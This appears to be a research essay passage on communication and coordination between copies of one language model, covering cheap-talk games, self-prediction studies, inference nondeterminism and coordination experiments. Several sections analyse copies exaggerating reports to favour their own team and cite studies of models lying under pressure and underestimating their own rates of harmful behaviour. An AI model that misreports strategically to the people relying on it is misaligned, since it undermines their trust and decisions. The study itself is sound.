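A copy whose team is happy with the average date has no reason to exaggerate, which removes the threshold. Messages can be arbitrarily precise near the average and become vaguer further from it. In the best equilibrium, the share of the variance that remains is b/(3 + 4b). This never exceeds a quarter, because even a very biased copy can credibly say whether its team wants to be early or late.

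With λ = 0.75, so that each copy gives its own team three times the weight of the other, the formulas give the following.

| Importance of coordination δ | Variance left when copies talk to each other | Variance left when they report to a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.6% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Very large | 10% | 10% |

As coordination becomes more important, the copies share more information with each other and less with the lead. Each copy becomes more willing to act on what the other says, so the other has less reason to exaggerate. But the lead increasingly compromises between the two dates, and each copy exaggerates to shift the compromise in its favor.

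The lead always gets better information than the copies give each other, but it doesn't always make better decisions, because each copy knows its own team's date exactly. Alonso and colleagues find that when the managers' bias, λ, is below 17/28 (about 0.61), letting the teams decide is better however much coordination matters. Reporting to a lead is better only when λ is above that threshold and coordination is important enough.

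A company could avoid the problem by setting λ to ½. Alonso and colleagues explain that this is usually a bad idea with human managers, who need a stake in their own division to put in the effort. A copy presumably doesn't need a stake to do its work, so a developer who runs both copies can write "weigh both teams equally" in both prompts. If the teams are separate principals, neither can write the other's prompt.

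### Simulating the sender

In all these equilibria, the receiver knows which message the sender would send for each possible fact. Between strangers, it is unclear where this knowledge would come from. A copy can try to produce it. B can open a fresh context, insert A's instructions and an invented storage file that needs a one-hour repair, and see what it writes. It can then do the same for two hours, three hours and so on. Bayes' rule turns the results into probabilities for the repair time:

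p(θ | m) ∝ p(θ) · p(m | θ, A's instructions).

If a copy in A's position writes "I need seven hours" only when the repair takes six and a half, B can reserve six and a half. If it writes the same thing for every repair, B can't tell from the message how long the repair will take. In the company with Alice, Carol and Bob, a copy learns very little from a claim that the other task suits Alice better if it would have made the same claim to hide a different reason.

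Messages from current models may be easy to decode in this way. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the role of the sender in the uniform version of Crawford and Sobel's game. Each prompt stated the fact, the bias and the payoffs. The models mostly announced the fact plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01 on a range of 1, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver can undo this constant exaggeration by subtracting the bias. With a bias of 0.12, the messages carried 82% of the information in an exact report, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. Whether the prompt stressed the sender's payoff or honesty made little difference.

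Training for honesty may be part of the reason, although a report with the bias added is not literally honest. The copy looking for a bicycle in Anthropic's market was similarly open. It announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend, which a shrewd buyer would have kept private.

The results don't contradict Crawford and Sobel, because the models weren't playing an equilibrium. If a sender expects B to subtract the bias, it would do better to exaggerate more. But the models' behaviour was reasonable in this experiment, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages themselves. With such a receiver, a sender whose exaggeration can be decoded loses b², while a sender that reports intervals loses V + b². When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models often named correct intervals and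 the other four almost never did. This hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

The experiment shows that the messages contained the information. It doesn't show whether a copy could extract that information by simulation, because no copy had to interpret the messages.

A may also anticipate that B will simulate it. If A expects B to subtract half an hour and adds a full hour instead, a faithful simulation includes that reasoning, and B subtracts an hour. B can undo any rule A follows, as long as different repair times lead to different messages. A gains only if it reasons further than B's simulation does, or if it habitually sends the same message for many repair times. Training could produce this habit. In simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite, senders that learned by playing the game tended to reveal less as their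 bias grew.

B also needs to know A's instructions, which are usually private. Suppose B knows only that A is equally likely to want no extra time or an extra hour, and that A adds whatever extra time it wants to its report. When A writes "seven hours", the repair takes either six or seven, so B reserves six and a half and is off by half an hour. Except for reports near the ends of the ten-hour range, the report still removes 97% of the variance in the repair time, more than the 81% removed in the best equilibrium when the bias is known to be half an hour.

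Identical weights also make comparing two senders' answers a less reliable safeguard. In theory, a receiver can often get the truth from two biased senders who know the same fact by asking both and, if their answers differ, doing something both would dislike. Wolitzky explains that neither sender then gains by lying as long as the other is truthful. But if B asks two exact copies of A at temperature 0, both exaggerate by the same amount, so their answers agree. B would learn more from a third copy that has read the storage code and works for neither team.

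### Showing the file

B could avoid all this by looking at the storage code itself. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this kind of disclosure in 1981. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008), Kartik describes their models as ones in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose A can either show B the file, which gives the repair time, or keep it closed. If A keeps it closed, B might at first assume the average of five hours. A then shows the file if the repair takes more than five hours, since B would otherwise reserve too little time. A also shows it if the repair takes less than four hours, because five hours would be further above A's target than the true time is below it. A keeps the file closed only for repairs of between four and five hours, so B should take a closed file to mean four and a half.

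But then A keeps the file closed only for repairs that take between three and a half and four and a half hours, so silence comes to mean four hours. Repeating the argument lowers this figure until it reaches zero, and A shows the file for every repair that takes any time at all.

The contrast with cheap talk is greatest when interests differ a lot. Kartik notes that a sender who can't lie then reveals everything, while cheap talk reveals nothing. He studies the cases in between, where something deters lying but doesn't prevent it, such as the risk of an audit. Senders then almost always exaggerate, and receivers allow for it. Receivers can still infer the lower values exactly, but near the top of the range the claims reach the maximum and bunch together. The stronger the deterrent, the closer the reports come to the truth. Training a model for honesty would have a similar effect if it made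 the model reluctant to misreport.

Copies can share raw context unusually easily. A can forward the whole storage file, and B will interpret it much as A did because it has the same weights. An ideal reader with the same goal as A could make do with a summary, but when their goals conflict, the summary is only a claim B can't verify, so B needs the file as evidence. B has to get the file from a source that A can't alter, such as the shared code repository, because A could change any text it pastes into a message.

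The argument that silence means a short repair also requires B to know that A has the file. If A may not have found it yet, A can conceal a short repair by staying silent, because B can't tell whether A is withholding the file or doesn't have it. A can also show a file that supports its request and withhold one that doesn't, if B doesn't know the second file exists.

Sometimes the principal doesn't want disclosure at all. Alice's agent could have proved why she wanted to avoid Bob by forwarding her private messages, which she had asked a colleague not to pass on. In Taraz and colleagues' scenario, stronger confidentiality instructions reduced the share of agents that revealed the preference from 71% to 1%. But when an agent refuses to give a reason, the others can still infer that it has one it may not share.

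## Tests of how well a model predicts its own copy

The argument so far has often relied on B working out what A will write. B can try to do this by rerunning A's prompt in a fresh context, as in the earlier simulation of a biased sender, or by predicting A's reply without first writing it out, as when it answers a question such as "Which function would you repair?" Researchers have tested both methods, but some of their experiments measure only how closely models resemble each other, which is easy to mistake for self-knowledge.

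### Running the same prompt twice

A rerun at temperature 0 may not reproduce A's text exactly, although in theory it should. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

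The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can determine which one it produces. After that, the two runs have different contexts and can diverge further.

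The order of addition can change between runs because servers handle requests from many users in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user controls. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the operations that produce a token give the same result every time if the server gets exactly the same set of requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips also change the output. In reasoning models, tiny differences in the first few tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

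Two Feynman runs picked at random matched in full less than 8% of the time, since no text made up more than 7.8% of the runs. But at the 103rd token they matched 98.4% of the time, and even the runs that differed there didn't contradict each other, because Queens is part of New York City. The 80 different texts have an entropy of at most log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits, spread over 1,000 tokens. For most purposes this is very little extra randomness, although it would matter if two copies had to produce the same text character for character.

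Developers can remove the effect. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 runs then gave the same text. The change slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% after LMSYS built the same idea into SGLang, a program for serving models. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable even above temperature 0. A developer can therefore run exact copies that share their random draws, with a moderate loss of speed.

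### The bits a twin lacks

Above temperature 0 and without a shared seed, rerunning A's prompt doesn't tell B which of the possible texts A wrote.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this spread with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. If texts of N tokens have a total entropy of H bits, the branching factor is

B = 2^(H/N).

The half bit per token in the earlier examples corresponds to a branching factor of 1.41. B would lack about 53 bits of a 200-token message if the branching factor were 1.2, and 200 bits if it were 2.

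Nobody can list every possible text to calculate H, but a modest number of samples gives a good estimate, because in long texts the average surprisal of the tokens a model draws comes close to the average entropy. The paper's subtitle states its main finding, that alignment, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, shrinks the model's "generative horizon". Messages between two copies of a tuned assistant should therefore have lower average surprisal than messages between two copies of its base model.

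Compression is another way to count the same bits. Arithmetic coding compresses text using a model's probabilities, storing each token in about as many bits as its surprisal. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the common compression program gzip reduces most text to about a third of its size, while arithmetic coding with a language model reduces text like Wikipedia to about a tenth. A tenth is 0.8 bits per character, or around 3 bits per token.

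People wrote Wikipedia, but when a model compresses text that it sampled itself, from the same context and at the same temperature, the expected length is the entropy of its own draws. At half a bit per token, that would be less than 2% of the original size. If the sender and receiver also shared the sampling seed, the length would be zero, because the receiver could regenerate the text. Both must calculate exactly the same probabilities, since a single rounding difference could garble everything after it. This kind of compression between copies therefore needs the deterministic software described above.

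Much of what B lacks is probably just wording. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a method based on asking questions, which can convey some replies in fewer than 10 bits because it doesn't try to reproduce the exact text.

### Asking a model what it would say

Identical weights guarantee the same output only for the same input, and a question about copy A's answer is a different input from the question A got. Suppose A has to complete "Near the summits of Mount" and writes "Fuji". If someone asks copy B for the second character of the answer it would give to that prompt, the right reply is "u", and B has to produce it without writing "Fuji" first.

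In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a number would be even or whether a choice would favour wealth, and compared these predictions with the models' actual answers at temperature 0. The models could not reason in writing before predicting. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets it had not seen in training.

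They then trained other models on the same examples to see whether another model could do as well. GPT-4o predicted Llama 3.1 70B with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5%. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4%. Adding examples beyond the first 10,000 barely improved a model's predictions of another model. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself.

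Memorised facts don't fully explain the advantage. Binder and colleagues changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any new questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about.

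That would also explain why the trained models did no better than the simple guess at predicting the length of a reply or the name of a story's main character, since a model can't simulate a long text while it computes a single token. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The training also didn't clearly improve GPT-4o's ability to coordinate with itself.

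Even after special training, these models got about half of the easy questions wrong. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know what a model would do can simply run it. Likewise, if B has A's prompt, running it is usually better than predicting what A would do.

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones can do some self-prediction without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested ten models on four tasks. When the models were asked to name a particular word in their upcoming reply, they were right between 38% and 60% of the time. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

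Two of their tasks are close to communication between copies. In one, a model sees a reply that it wrote in another context and has to pick which of five prompts with the same meaning produced it. The models scored between 36% and 61%, compared with 20% for chance, so a copy can recover some information about another copy's context from its message, but far from all of it. In the other task, a model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word and a fresh copy has to guess it. Every model succeeded more than 90% of the time, which leaves little room to show that being a copy helps.

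Naphade and colleagues also asked models to predict, without reasoning in writing, which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. A model can therefore sometimes anticipate the result of its reasoning without doing all of it, which affects how much work a message can save.

### Privileged access or resemblance

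A model might predict itself well without special access to its own workings, because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to distinguish special access from similarity. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence the model gave a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start.

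The answers showed no such advantage. They matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of very different ones, but being the same model added nothing once Song and colleagues controlled for similarity. A second experiment, on which word should continue a text, gave the same result. On this evidence, similarity accounts for any advantage a model has in predicting itself. Naphade and colleagues used other models, not near-twins, as the outsiders, so similarity could explain their result too. However, Song and colleagues did not train their models for self-prediction, and they accept that larger closed models might behave differently.

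For two exact copies, it hardly matters which side is right, because a copy resembles its twin as closely as it resembles itself, so B benefits either way. This fits Jack Lindsey's reading of the studies in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey, of Anthropic, thinks models predict themselves better than others can because of the concepts they have learned, but that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing. The more serious problem for copies is that the link was weak even within one model. In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's answers and the probabilities it assigned never exceeded 0.25.

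Other apparent cases of self-knowledge rest on clues that other models can also use. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judge which temperature had been used. Other models made the same judgement from only the prompt and the sentence. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than the others, and it tended to report a low temperature whenever the prompt had asked for a "factual" sentence.

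*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found the same problem in tests where models predict labels that researchers compute from the models' internal states. In one test, a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, and the label measures how strongly the model still favors that fact. Gemma 3 27B got 48% of the labels right after seeing examples, while a simple classifier got 57% using only the model's initial encoding of two names in the prompt, before the model had processed them in context.

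Some evidence also supports privileged access, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a separate model predicted a model's behaviour better from that model's own explanation of its answer than from an explanation by a model from another family. This held for every family compared. A reader may therefore learn something about A's later choices from A's explanation that they wouldn't learn from a plausible explanation by another model.

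### Predicting habits

B may need to know more than A's answer to one prompt. In the server example, it would help B to know how often A exaggerates. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed nine kinds of behaviour under different conditions, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The behaviours included lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relationship.

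| What the models saw | The model asked about itself | The model asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself gave the worst predictions in both rows. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which doesn't require asking a model anything, predicted better than any of these methods, at 0.53. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own past rates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 using the same record.

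The models' answers also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). The models know roughly how AI assistants behave, so the test mostly measured resemblance between models rather than how well each predicts itself. There was individual behaviour to predict, though. In the tests where models act as agents under a company's policy, up to 97% of the variation that could be measured reliably was specific to one model.

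These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its answer to a single prompt in one pass, so training can teach it to report that answer. No single pass represents how often the model does something across hundreds of prompts.

The tests also showed a bias that matters when copies have different goals. Where a high rate would be harmful, models estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. If B judges whether A might mislead it by asking itself "Would I do that?", its answer will probably be too favourable. B would do better to run A's instructions several times and count how often the result is misleading.

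Training only partly solves the problem. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how each model had behaved before fine-tuning. Training can also make copies differ, because if a developer trains B to predict A and leaves A alone, B no longer has the same weights as A.

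### Small differences in the prompt

Experiments on prompt sensitivity rerun a model with slightly different prompts to measure how far two copies' answers diverge.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, test whether a model can predict the results of such reruns. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini in all ten. When shown both versions, each model said the change would not affect its answer.

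Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake with code. It predicted that naming variables "for_", "while_" and "range_" would make no difference, but when the prompt asked for those names, it wrote an explicit loop in all five runs, compared with two of five without that request. Zeng and colleagues chose these failures as illustrations. Across 18 models and nine types of question, they found that models had some ability to predict their own behavior, but it was limited and did not simply rise with general ability. Reinforcement learning improved it, but the gains did not consistently point to privileged access.

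Prompt changes that preserve meaning can also change a model's answer. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists wording, templates and even small spelling errors among the causes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites an extreme case, an experiment in which changing details such as option labels could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. If a difference between two prompts changes the answer in a fraction f of cases, two copies at temperature 0 match with probability 1 − f. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an evidential reasoner would stop cooperating once f exceeded 2/7, or about 29%.

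Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger models, fine-tuned models and models that use all their weights for every token were less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Including worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. However, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark on which even high-performing models did much worse with the least favourable wording of a request, and the least favourable wording was often unpredictable.

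Qin and colleagues also found that how combinations of words in the prompt contribute to an output could shift greatly after a trivial change, even when the output stayed the same. Two copies that agree on which function to repair may therefore have reached that choice differently, and may disagree at the next step.

The text a copy has already read has similar effects. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews studies which found that answers depend on the order of examples, on irrelevant text and on where in the prompt a fact appears. These findings make it plausible that two copies would disagree after reading the same log and test report in opposite orders, as in the earlier example. B therefore can't assume that an unexpected answer from A means A has found new evidence. To check by rerunning A, B needs A's context word for word rather than a summary.

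## Games between copies, with and without messages

If a copy can predict what another copy will choose, the two should do well even without messages in games where each one's payoff depends on both choices. Researchers can run such games thousands of times, then let the copies exchange messages and measure how much the results improve.

Good results have two possible explanations. If two copies have to name the same number between 1 and 10, both may say "7" out of shared habit, without thinking about the other player, because the model usually says "7" when asked for a number. Or each copy may work out that its twin will probably say "7" and choose it for that reason. The distinction matters most when the copies have to do different things, because a shared habit then makes them clash.

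### Matching and differing without messages

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, ran about 53,000 games without messages on 13 models. Eleven were small open-weight models, and two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were commercial. Each game had a single round, and each copy knew only that the other players ran the same model. In the two-player games, both copies saw a table of payoffs for two to ten actions, and each gave a probability for every action.

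The score compares the pair's total payoff *a* with three reference points. O is the highest total in the table and W is the lowest. N is the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, meaning the lowest-paying one in which both players use the same odds. The score is

s = (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and

s = (a − N)/(N − W) if a is below N.

So 0 means that the copies did as well as in this equilibrium, 1 is the best possible outcome and −1 is the worst.

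A shared habit can raise or lower this score, depending on the game. Suppose two copies each choose between two actions, and each gets 1 point if their choices match. In the worst symmetric equilibrium, both choose at random and the pair gets 1 point on average, so N is 1, O is 2 and W is 0. A model that picks the first action 80% of the time matches its copy 68% of the time and scores 0.36. If the game instead pays for choosing different actions, the same habit scores −0.36. A model that always picks the first action scores 1 in the first game and −1 in the second.

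Several open-weight models showed this pattern. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.7 or more in the stag hunt, which resembles Aumann's choice between a joint plan and a safe one, and in a game about contributing to a shared fund. It scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose different actions. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the "battle of the sexes", where both players want to match but each prefers a different action, so two copies that both choose their own favourite always clash. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

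Most open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. A positive score in this game is weak evidence that a model reasoned about its twin and cooperated in the way Hofstadter defended, because the baseline is very low. With the payoffs from the earlier example, mutual defection is the equilibrium and also gives the lowest total in the table, so no pair can score below 0. Two players who flip coins would average 4.5 points between them and score 0.625.

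The commercial models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, including the one where the copies had to choose differently. A shared habit can't explain its score in that game, because with two actions, copies that use the same odds choose differently at most half the time, which scores 0. The copies must have used some difference between them. Most likely, they used the fact that the experiment addressed one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, although Sinishaw and colleagues write in their discussion that the copies had no player index to break the tie.

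Sinishaw and colleagues also put four to six copies of each open-weight model into two teams. With two actions to choose from, every model scored above 0 in a game that pays only if each team reaches a target number, but eight of the eleven scored below 0 in a game that pays the teams for making similar choices. With three actions, nearly all scores fell below 0. Even Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models in the team games, dropped from 0.13 to −0.12 in the game about similar choices.

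One possible reason is the number of combinations. Three copies can split between two actions in four ways and between three actions in ten, so two such teams have 16 possible outcomes with two actions and 100 with three. With a single twin, the number of actions made little difference, perhaps because each copy had only one other choice to think about. The team results are less certain than the two-player ones because each team game ran only eight or nine times and the commercial models did not take part.

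### One distinguishing bit

As we saw earlier, calling two copies Leader and Follower did not help them divide eight coloured balls, because they had no rule for using the names. To help them find one, Yuan and colleagues then told each copy to work out whether the task calls for the same target or different ones, put the targets in order, and take the part that its role gives it. They varied only the labels and the temperature. The table shows how often pairs divided all eight targets within ten steps, with 150 runs per entry.

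| Temperature | Identical descriptions | "A0" and "A1" | "Leader" and "Follower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 92.7% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

With identical descriptions at temperature 0, one pair in 150 finished, which is close to the prediction from Angluin's theorem that exact copies always fail. Either pair of labels gave each copy one bit of information, which of the two it was, and this solved the problem almost completely. The copies therefore needed both a difference between them and a rule for using it. When they had to choose the same target, they succeeded every time at every temperature, with or without labels.

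Raising the temperature helped little. If both copies picked among the remaining targets with equal odds, they would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time, because ten steps leave room for six clashes. At a temperature of 1, the model's copies finished in time only 11% of the time. The model's odds were evidently so concentrated on a few favourites that independent draws still usually produced the same choice. A developer who wants copies to diverge at random would do better to put a different random number in each prompt.

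Copies of some models manage to choose differently without such instructions. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged copies in rings of three, five or eleven. Each copy saw only its neighbours' colours and chose one of two colours, trying to differ from them. If all the copies start with the same colour and all of them switch, they clash again. Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano got stuck in this way and avoided only 1% to 4% of the avoidable clashes. Copies of o3 avoided 57% to 73%. Some o3 copies decided in their private notes to wait a round before switching, which let their neighbours resolve the clash.

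In a smaller trial, GPT-5.1 proposed that the copy with the smallest number should switch while the others stay. Parsaee and colleagues gave the notes from a successful o3 run to copies of o3-mini, which had failed without them. With the notes, these copies escaped the loop in two of three trials. So a weaker model can sometimes use a written rule that it doesn't find itself. But o3's strategy wasn't especially good. A simple program that switched 30% of the time prevented 75% to 83% of the avoidable clashes.

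### Shared habit or reasoning about the twin

The blog post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes an experiment in which five models from different companies tried to match each other's answers to 75 short prompts. All five chose "7" as a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" as a minor lake. In the comments, one reader attributes the agreement to shared bias. The reply quotes Claude's written reasoning, in which the model looks for a "Schelling point", an option that stands out to everyone. This reasoning is evidence that the model considered the other players, but it might have given the same answer anyway. Testing this would require asking the same questions without mentioning other players.

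In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with more than 20 models, using multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered for an earlier study. Players told to "pick" simply choose an option. Those told to "guess" try to name the option that a partner picks, and those told to "coordinate" try to choose the same option as each other.

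The table shows how often two randomly chosen answers agree, multiplied by the number of options. Choosing options at random gives a value of about 1. With five options, a value of 2 means two answers agree 40% of the time.

| Players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam questions | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
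| People, Nottingham questions | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People rarely agreed when they picked for themselves, but agreed much more often when they tried to match. The models agreed nearly as often when picking for themselves as when trying to match, so most of their agreement came from shared habits. Trying to match raised agreement by 0.73 and 0.98 for people, but by no more than 0.29 for either family of models.

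The figures for Llama and Qwen pool several models from each family, so they don't describe exact copies. Aharon and colleagues find that agreement rises substantially when all the players come from one family, because their answers vary less. Shared habits would also produce this effect.

More reasoning did not clearly improve agreement. Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two open-weight models from OpenAI, and the highest settings sometimes reduced it. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. Models often explained this choice by saying that another language model would probably do the same. The models were reasoning about their partner, but this approach fails if the partner's list is in a different order, and the researchers had shuffled the options.

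Shuffling a list is a good test for habit. Yuan and colleagues gave pairs of copies the same targets in the same order and asked them to choose the same one each time. Without special instructions for coordinating, 96.7% of the pairs completed the task. When one copy saw the list in a shuffled order, only 0.7% did, even though the rules warned that the orders might differ. When the copies had to choose different targets, shuffling raised success from 40.7% to 92%. Each copy was mostly taking the first target on its own list.

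When the instructions told copies to derive their own order, 92% of the pairs still matched after shuffling, often because both copies sorted the targets by name. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) approaches the same problem through training. Its algorithm looks for strategies that work with a new partner when the players have no good way to break the game's symmetries.

Asking each copy to predict its twin's choice gives less clear results. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, copies predicted correctly more than 90% of the time when they had to match, but only about 30% of the time when they had to differ. When the copies have to match, each can predict its own favourite and be right without understanding anything about its twin. When they have to differ, the twin is also making a prediction and may move away from the target the first copy expects it to take.

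The instruction to predict raised the copies' success at dividing targets from 40.7% to 72.7% but lowered their success at matching from 96.7% to 86.7%. Habit alone can't account for these changes, so the copies reasoned about each other to some extent, though this hurt their results where their habits already agreed.

### Changing what a copy knows about its partner

Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing that the other player is a twin by keeping the game fixed and changing only whether the players are told. Sinishaw and colleagues told every copy that it was playing a twin, so their results can't show whether the information helped. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without this information.

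In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gets 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, but this takes 5 points off their score. She can also turn a lamp on or leave it off without losing points, but the players have not agreed which animal "on" stands for. Either player can end the game for a small reward.

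With an unknown partner, the best plan is to remove the wall and get 5 points. With a copy that reads the lamp the same way, using the lamp is better because it earns all 10. Gemini 3 Pro consistently treated "on" as "cat" and succeeded with a copy of itself, but did badly with other models.

Hayler and colleagues then added a statement that the partner was an identical instance of the same model. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall as Alice fell from about 75% to about 5%. In the remaining games, it turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw. Bob therefore learned nothing from the lamp, and guessing earns the pair 0 points on average. GPT-5.2 behaved as if both copies shared a code, although it had no consistent one. The statement also made two smaller models less likely to remove the wall.

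In this experiment, the information changed the models' choices, which suggests they weren't just following a fixed habit, but it didn't help them coordinate. More reasoning again affected models differently. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the safe option more often, while Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini coordinated less well.

A written principle worked better. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid plans that depend on an arbitrary convention, Alice consistently removed the wall. But a pair that follows this principle gives up the 10 points that twins with a reliable code could earn. The principle also kept copies from forming conventions in games where they had time to do so.

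*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) describes another useful design, which varies what each player knows about the other. A tailor and a surgeon have to choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's job, "stitches" is the natural choice because it fits both. In a second version, the tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor and can rely only on their own job, so both should choose "scalpel". A model that tends to pick "stitches" would do well in the first version and fail in the second, so a model that changes its answer correctly must be taking its partner's knowledge into account. Two copies of one model could play the two parts.

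### What one-word messages add

Alice's lamp carries a message whose meaning the players have to invent. Copies that can write English already have words for what they intend.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran a pilot study of a four-player stag hunt with and without letting each player send one word first. When the four players were different models, cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them. Groups of two pairs from the same model families went from 52.2% to 100%. Their average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30 points and no longer varied between games.

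The messages therefore added less in absolute terms when the players were more alike, as one would expect. But it isn't clear why similar players cooperated more without messages. When players choose at the same time, a model can respond to who its partners are only if it learns this from its prompt or an earlier round. The difference could also come from the habits of the particular models in the groups.

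The messages worked even though Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate means little in this kind of game. The models evidently relied on the promises and mostly kept them. Training for honesty may be one reason, but the experiment didn't test this. It also had no comparison with meaningless messages, which would have shown whether the content mattered.

Messages did not always raise payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou also had four models play a ten-round game in which they could contribute to a shared fund and pay to punish each other. The game multiplied the contributions and divided them among the players.

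| Multiplier | Contributions without messages | With messages | Average payoff without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
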